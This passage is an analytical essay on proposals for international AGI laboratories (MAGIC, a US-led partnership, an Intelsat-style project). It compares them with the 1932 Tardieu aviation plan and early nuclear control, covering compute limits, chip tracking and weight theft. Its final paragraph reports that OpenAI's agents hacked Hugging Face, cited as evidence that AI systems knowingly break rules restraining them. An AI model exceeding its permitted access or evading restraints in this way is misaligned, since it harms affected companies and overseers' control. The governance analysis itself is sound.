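*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. All countries could join, perhaps after the United States and China had taken the lead. Members would ban every training run of more than 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. This was about a twentieth of what GPT-4, which was already on sale, had needed, so no company could have trained another model on that scale. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

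MAGIC would begin with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to design equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would build something more powerful only if it succeeded, and otherwise would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, perhaps medical ones, which it could give to every member at little cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the profits "equitably", but Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for doing so.

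The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with its computers isolated from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. The proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would encourage a greater variety of ideas but be harder to guard.

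To enforce the ban, governments would require cloud computing companies to block training runs above the limit. States would verify one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud companies already monitor the size of their customers' training runs, so domestic enforcement would need no new systems.

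Several of the largest AI developers own their data centres, so they would be policing themselves. A government that wanted to conceal a training run could also order its own cloud companies to help. The plan relies on mutual verification to expose such cheating but does not explain how that verification would work.

The proposal deliberately leaves aside political feasibility. More surprisingly, it has no voting rule, although someone would have to decide when a system was safe enough to enlarge or release. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, promises democratic oversight and also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. Neither version sets clear rules about who would control MAGIC, which it would need if it both built the technology and policed would-be competitors.

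### A US-led allied partnership

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. He instead proposes a partnership of the American government, allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and elsewhere, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a lead contractor works with firms from several allied countries, and governments that contribute more get better access. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

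The partners would start with a pilot. They would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it went into production, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model there. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with a larger data centre every year or two. Users in member countries could use the model over the internet, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies. Belfield likens the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium for power stations, because inspectors would have to make sure licensees did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous abilities.

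Chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a fixed period, so other developers would always be a generation behind. This could give the partnership close to a monopoly, even though no law or treaty would ban private frontier models. Chipmakers would need a good reason to turn away other customers, and China would continue trying to make its own chips.

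Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and an American national project on seven criteria. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. Some of the high rankings depend on other governments having influence, but he expects the United States to make the decisions and only consult the others. He responds that allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain, or leave.

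The allies' threat to leave would be effective early on, while the project still needed their money and chips. It would be much weaker once a powerful model was running in an American data centre, which they could not take with them. They could still refuse to supply parts for the next data centre.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that has examined several forms of international project. The paper includes a draft treaty, and its design is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. It is presented as work in progress, and its author does not plan to continue this line of research.

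Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States formed Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen types of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

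The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, in the hope that China would then be more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

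Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate a meaningful part of AI research. According to Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, this exception is meant to restrict the most dangerous abilities while speeding up helpful ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives forecasting and ethical deliberation as examples of helpful abilities, but treats it as uncertain whether developers could separate them from the dangerous ones.

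Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would receive some of the profits, access to certain models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The offer to outsiders is more generous than the allied partnership's. It might persuade a small country with no prospect of building AGI, but China would have to weigh these benefits against giving up its own frontier development.

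### How much the votes would be worth

In the Intelsat plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Forethought thinks a single training run might cost a trillion dollars by 2030. If the project cost that much, the eight allied founders would pay $150 billion, or just under $19 billion each on average.

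Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. Companies would have no vote, and the plan leaves unclear whether shares held by non-member countries would carry votes.

These details could determine whether the allies had any power. Suppose that companies bought all the shares on sale and non-members could not vote. Only the founders would then have votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52 out of 67, or 78%, enough for the United States to take even major decisions alone. But if the rule required two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes, the nine founders' combined 67% would be barely enough, and a single founder with an average shareholding could block any major decision.

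Forethought's summary of the plan requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, in addition to the two-thirds vote, so the United States would always need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote. This omission is probably an oversight, but it might allow the United States to amend the treaty by itself.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to any exclusive laboratory is that whoever controlled it might control far more than AI. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider whether the first successful AGI project could become a world government in practice. They conclude that a coalition of democracies should build AGI, under rules that everyone understands to be temporary. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because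 each member will fear the others and insist on safeguards.

In addition to its voting rules, the project would, if the technology permits, encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI.

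These measures would help most if someone tried to take a locked model. A model in daily use has to be unlocked, at least inside the chips, and a government that controlled the site might find a way to copy it or disconnect the switches. The measures could also cause problems. Under the current plan, six allies could apparently unlock the weights without American consent. If each founder could use the switches alone, one government could shut down a trillion-dollar project to win an unrelated dispute. The United States might reject both arrangements.

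The temporary rules would last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members reduced American control when they renegotiated, but the United States had less to lose from sharing a telephone network. If AGI gave its controller close to the power that MacAskill and Hadshar consider possible, five years might be too long to wait, because the other members would by then have little bargaining power.

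Belfield instead accepts that his partnership might reduce about four frontier projects to one, but argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that the market will stay open. But four competing companies still give customers and governments some choice, and they can expose each other's mistakes.

### Theft of the weights

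A joint laboratory would have more members than a national one, and so more people who might betray it. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. He also cites five security levels for AI laboratories defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2024 he judged that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

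Belfield proposes limiting this risk by putting American security agencies in charge of the data centres. The United States has experience of limiting such risks because it already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. But researchers might have to work in windowless rooms, surrender their phones, and answer questions about their finances and sex lives. Some governments also exclude people with close relatives in hostile states. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder.

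Security also conflicts with broad membership. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while far fewer people had access to the most advanced research. Intelsat, by contrast, gave its members free access to its technical information. Excluding most members from the research would reduce the risk of theft, but those members would have to trust a laboratory they could not properly inspect.

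### Detecting secret training

A ban would achieve little if states could break it undetected. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. This is partly why the proposals focus on chips.

Belfield describes several ways to track or control AI chips. Each chip could have an identity number in an international register. A trusted computer would check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip smuggled to another continent would answer too late. Designers could also make chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it electronically. The location check reveals where a chip is but not what it is doing, and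 the approval system needs new hardware, so neither would control all the chips companies already own.

Limits on compute also become less effective with time, as a weight limit on airliners would have. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. Some of this comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a limit on the number of operations, but some comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed. If algorithms accounted for about half of the improvement, that number would fall by a factor of three every two years. Training a model as capable as GPT-4 would then fall below MAGIC's limit after about five years.

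Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improved. This would keep dangerous models within the ban, but inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, and more ordinary research would need permission. Forethought would also let its project change the limit. Forethought's starting limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, so it would restrict far fewer companies but give less warning of an unusually efficient model.

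### Why the leader would join

The United States has the most to contribute to a joint project and could reasonably prefer to act alone. Forethought proposes several inducements for it to join. Allies would share the cost, provide talented researchers, and guarantee American developers priority access to scarce chips. The United States would keep control of nearly everything except a short list of major decisions.

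Intelsat shows that a country in this position can choose to share. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to launch a satellite network on its own, and its allies put little pressure on it. It still committed to an international system before consulting them. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a purely American network would not have provided, and it needed ground stations in other countries. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and greater military uses, but notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which favours sharing.

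Allies could use this dependence as leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea have other essential suppliers. Forethought imagines these countries refusing to supply the United States, or selling to China. Belfield thinks they might even build a rival project, but doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. Forethought replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the allies would be asking for so little. That is plausible, but smaller demands would also do less to restrain the United States.

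Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders come to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Other countries would then fear losing all their influence and might take much greater risks to avoid it. But leaders who expected this would also have the strongest reason to keep AGI for themselves.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race with China could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI, and that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has good reason to cooperate with China on safety. An allied laboratory might make that harder by convincing China that a hostile coalition was trying to reach superintelligence first. Belfield hopes that inspections and shared safety assessments would reassure China, since allies could not easily prepare a surprise attack together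 in secret, though this would be more convincing if the allies had a vote.

### The position in October 2026

By early October 2026 no group of governments appeared to have adopted any of the exclusive designs. American politics favoured competition. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

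The companies had begun to discuss coordination. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), he called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Under these proposals, the companies would be inspected and would slow down, but they would remain separate and keep their own chips and weights.

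Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (Axios, 2026). The channel could make a misunderstanding less likely after an accident or cyberattack. But neither government committed to limiting its training runs or sharing a laboratory.

Europe has gone furthest towards pooling resources. Belfield noted in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the partnership behind them to a CERN for AI. That November the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" that brings together computing power, data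 and researchers for AI in science. Like CERN, RAISE gives scientists resources that few universities could afford, but it does not restrict the American and Chinese companies that build most frontier models.

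## How far the comparison holds

MAGIC, the exclusive consortium, is the AI plan closest to the Tardieu plan. Each plan gives one international body a monopoly and bans everyone else from operating the largest airliners, in Tardieu's case, or the largest training runs, in MAGIC's. The ban and the joint body depend on each other, because a government could build its own fleet or model if there were no ban, and many members would refuse a ban that left them without large airliners or more advanced AI.

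A shared research centre is a poor match for internationalised civil aviation because it restricts nobody. It has more in common with Bouché's proposed fund for European airlines, under which the airlines would have stayed independent. Proposals to put independent evaluators inside AI companies resemble the supervision that Britain preferred.

Even the match with MAGIC is imperfect. Tardieu would have given the League an airline and an air force, each with its own aircraft. A single advanced AI system might do both scientific and military work, so whoever directed the laboratory could hold both civil and military power. France also wanted to share a service that already existed, and the delegates at Geneva knew roughly what an airliner could do, whereas MAGIC's members would agree to share systems that nobody has yet built.

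The table below compares the French proposals of February and April 1932 with MAGIC and with the Intelsat design, which has a similar ban but gives the United States most of the votes.

| | French proposals, 1932 | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan restricts | Large airliners and heavy bombers | Large training runs | Large training runs |
| Where the line falls | An unladen weight, left blank | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
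| Who holds the restricted thing in a crisis | The League by right, but in practice whichever state an airliner is in | The consortium, at an isolated site in a neutral country | The project, with half its computing in the United States and the weights divided among the founders |
| What the leading power gains or loses | The United States loses control of its large airliners and gains little safety | The United States loses its companies' lead and gains protection from rivals' AI | The United States shares the cost and keeps 52% of the shares |
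| Who owns the industry | Subsidised airlines | Private companies | Private companies, which the project would hire |
| Whether security guarantees come first | Yes | Not addressed | No, though outsiders receive a promise about their sovereignty |

### A line that drifts

Unladen weight and training compute are both easy to measure, and planners chose each as a proxy for a dangerous ability that is harder to measure. Both proxies become less reliable as designs improve, but this happens much faster with training compute.

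In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A sixfold gain lies just outside this range but is still a plausible fast case, because Epoch's researchers found quicker progress in 2025 when they compared models across many tests.

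If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C/gᵗ operations after t years. The table shows the result for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
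| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

Suppose governments wanted to keep this capability out of private hands, set a limit of 10²⁵ operations to leave a tenfold margin, and agreed to review it after two years. At the threefold rate, training the model would still require slightly more computing than the limit allowed at the time of the review. At the sixfold rate, it would require only about a quarter of the permitted computing by then, and companies would have been legally able to train the model for more than eight months. Governments would not know in advance which rate to expect. The rates are also averages over past models, and some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so a small laboratory might gain less than the table suggests.

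Aircraft improved far more slowly than AI. Among the British airliners closest to a 3-ton limit in 1932, the best could lift 72% of its empty weight and the worst 33%, a ratio of about 2.2. At a threefold yearly rate of improvement, AI developers achieve a gain of that size in less than nine months. No designer could have matched two years of improvement at that rate, which would have meant making a 3-ton aircraft do the work of a 27-ton one.

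Lowering the limit would also achieve less in AI. A disarmament conference that reduced the weight limit could have ordered owners to hand over any aircraft over the new limit. A lower compute limit would apply only to future training runs, so developers would still have the models they had already trained. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, a compute limit can only delay the danger.

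### Copies and chips

The comparison holds less well for theft, because model weights can be copied. If Germany had seized an airliner at Berlin, the international service would have lost it and known at once. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. The League's right to requisition its airliners would have been of some use after a seizure, because the League could at least have named the missing aircraft and demanded them back. A laboratory could not usefully recover a stolen model, since the thief could return one copy and keep another.

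A thief who stole the model's weights would still need chips to run it, and a great many to run it at scale. The laboratory could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among its members, whereas an airliner on a German aerodrome had no comparable protection from the German government. AI planners therefore have better defences against a host government than the French had, but much worse defences against a spy.

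The supply of chips gives AI planners another advantage. The French scheme would have left aircraft factories under national control, but so few companies can make the most advanced AI chips that a group of governments could restrict both the chips and the AI systems built with them.

This advantage depends on a few places and the policies of a few governments. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. They think an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A consortium that relied on denying chips to outsiders would need its members to resist such sales for years.

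### What the leader would give up

In 1932 the United States was too far from Europe to fear its airliners. Distance does not protect it from AI, because people can misuse a model from anywhere with an internet connection. The United States therefore has a stronger security reason to join an AI project than it had to join an international airline.

A government that leads in AI may also have more to lose by sharing its technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, observe that extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack. They see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a country's power. A government that expects each advance to bring a further advantage has a reason to keep its lead for itself.

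The Intelsat design deals with this by letting the United States keep most of the control, which makes American consent more likely but Chinese consent less likely. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND conclude that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead (cited in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Germany made much the same complaint about the Tardieu plan. China is in a stronger position than Germany was, because no treaty forbids it to develop frontier AI and it can keep doing so if it dislikes the terms.

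### Who would have to be bought out

European governments could consider pooling their airlines partly because they were already subsidising them. An airline that refused to join an international service would have lost its subsidy and probably gone out of business.

AI companies are much less dependent on governments. The leading ones have large revenues and investors who expect those revenues to grow. The law professor Simon Chesterman considers the division between public and private power more important for AI than the rivalry between East and West. He notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's count for 2022. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

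Governments could buy the AI companies, force them to stop, or hire them as contractors. Buying them would cost far more than buying the obsolete airliners of 1932. Hiring them would be easier, but a joint board might then struggle to control its contractor. Chesterman notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation and later took in investors to pay for computing. When its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the board left. Governments would back an international board, but it too would depend on staff and investors who could take their skills and money elsewhere.

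The difference in ownership is probably the largest obstacle that planners cannot prepare for by studying the aviation history. The French worried about which governments would control the airlines and hardly had to consider whether the airlines could resist.

### Whether guarantees must come first

France would not give up its heavy bombers until other powers had promised to help defend it. Most of the allies in the Intelsat design already have such a promise through long-standing defence treaties with the United States, so they could join an AI laboratory without first settling the question that divided Britain and France.

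An agreement that included China, or asked it to stand aside, would raise the question again. If the Intelsat project succeeded, China would be relying on the members' promise to respect its sovereignty when it was least able to resist a breach. A French government in 1932 that doubted the League's promises could still have relied on its own fighters and light bombers.

American opponents of atomic control made a demand similar to France's. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, was among those who thought the United States could give up the bomb only after there was an enforceable ban on war. These opponents largely thought such a ban impossible, so their condition amounted to a refusal. A modern government could refuse in the same way by demanding perfect verification.

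### What writers on AI have taken from aviation

The aviation schemes and the early plans for atomic energy had a common origin. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) describes how British and American internationalists kept their plans for an international air force alive during the Second World War, then turned to atomic energy after August 1945. Many of the same hopes motivated both campaigns, so their failures are not wholly independent tests of international control.

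In his review of Zaidi's book, Chesterman points out that it mentions AI only once, on the last page, so later readers have drawn most of the lessons for AI. He also notes that the early plans for a world force often relied in practice on the armed services of particular countries, usually the planner's own, under an international flag. The American-led AI partnership could be suspected of the same thing, since its data centres would be in the United States and American agencies would guard them.

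He also traces the idea of an international force into the United Nations Charter. Under Article 43, members are to make forces available to the Security Council by special agreement, but in eighty years no member has concluded one. Governments that accept a joint institution in principle can still avoid giving it anything. Members could do the same under an AI treaty that left their contributions of chips to be negotiated later.

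In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, attributes the failure of atomic control to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It also says the loss of power in arms control is "largely symbolic". The first claim is reasonable, but the second does not fit civil aviation, where the League's sole right to requisition airliners, even in a country under invasion, would have taken real power from governments.

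### The case for the nuclear precedent

Most writers who look for a precedent choose nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951, and suggest in a footnote that aviation may be the "next best analogy". Their preference for the nuclear case deserves some weight because Zaidi has studied both technologies closely. They chose it because people recognised the bomb's power at once, many thought it threatened human survival, and the country with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Nothing comparable happened in 1932, when several countries had bombers and the one with the most airliners refused to share control of them.

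The nuclear plans were also closer to MAGIC in some respects than the Tardieu plan was. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the American government. They assumed that inspection alone would fail, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mining and refining and have a monopoly on every activity with military uses. It would research both peaceful and military applications, while states could run power stations on fuel that it supplied.

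The report addressed the danger that a host country might seize the authority's property. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. France had proposed no such rule for airliners. An AI project could spread its data centres in the same way, but if each held a complete model, thieves would have more places to steal it from.

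The consultants also expected to supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Such fuel was technically impossible, though experts at the time believed in it. The Brussels committee of 1927 had been similarly confident that civil aircraft would become less useful in war. Some AI planners now hope to separate helpful abilities from dangerous ones, and they would be wise to test whether the two can be separated before a treaty depends on it.

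The official American version, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, was harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, so the United States would have learned Soviet secrets before it gave up anything. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

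Zaidi and Dafoe believe that better policymaking would not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to the Soviet government to threaten its existence. Agreeing on the order of steps was equally hard, because each stage favoured one side. An AI agreement would face both problems. Inspectors at a data centre might see the work of many customers, including armed forces, whereas a uranium plant mainly processes uranium. AI inspections could therefore expose more secrets than nuclear ones, unless inspectors could rely on devices that reported only the size of a training run.

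The argument over the veto is also relevant to AI. Critics such as Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, replied to Baruch that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act whatever the voting rules were. Similarly, the elaborate voting shares in the Intelsat design would matter when members decided what to build and release, but much less if the United States took over the data centres.

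Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. Many officials ignored such advice and expected the American monopoly to last much longer, partly because they thought Soviet industry was too backward, so they saw less need for a bargain. Leaders who believe their country is far ahead in AI could make the same mistake.

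### The case against it

Critics of the nuclear comparison stress the differences between the technologies. Chesterman describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use particular materials, and AI as a loose term for something with very wide uses. Atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. He argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw no political appetite for one on the scale of the nuclear inspectorate. In 2024, UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact that did not mention an agency.

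Zaidi and Dafoe list similar differences. In several of these respects, the airliners of 1932 were closer to modern AI than the atomic bomb was.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Large airliners, 1932 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Governments | Companies, with heavy subsidies | Companies |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Small, but established in many countries | Very wide |
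| Secrecy | Very high | Low | Mixed, with much published research |
| What inspectors could count | Mines and plants | Aircraft | Chips, but not easily what they compute |
| Evidence of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Limited raids in the First World War | A few serious incidents, and forecasts |

Aviation is therefore the better precedent for deciding how to restrict a technology that civilians already use. Officials in 1932 had to choose a measurable limit, decide what to do with existing companies, and keep useful services running. The Americans in 1946 could largely ignore these problems because there was no civilian nuclear industry to disrupt. The nuclear case is more useful for judging how a leading power and its main rival might bargain.

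Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, argues that a comparison can supply concepts, show which methods will not work, and encourage people to discuss ambitious plans, even when the technologies differ greatly. Ruling out methods is the most convincing use, because a planner who knows why a nuclear safeguard worked can check whether AI meets the same conditions. The encouragement is weaker support for a joint laboratory, because governments took the Baruch Plan and the Tardieu plan seriously enough to debate them but adopted neither.

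The last row of the table may matter most for timing. Chesterman wrote in early 2025 that AI had caused no visible harm comparable to Hiroshima. He feared that global institutions that might have helped prevent the first true AI emergency would come too late to avert the second. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. The incident was serious, but far less so than the destruction of a city. In this respect, AI planners are closer to the delegates of 1932, who had to decide how much to give up because of a predicted catastrophe that had not yet happened.
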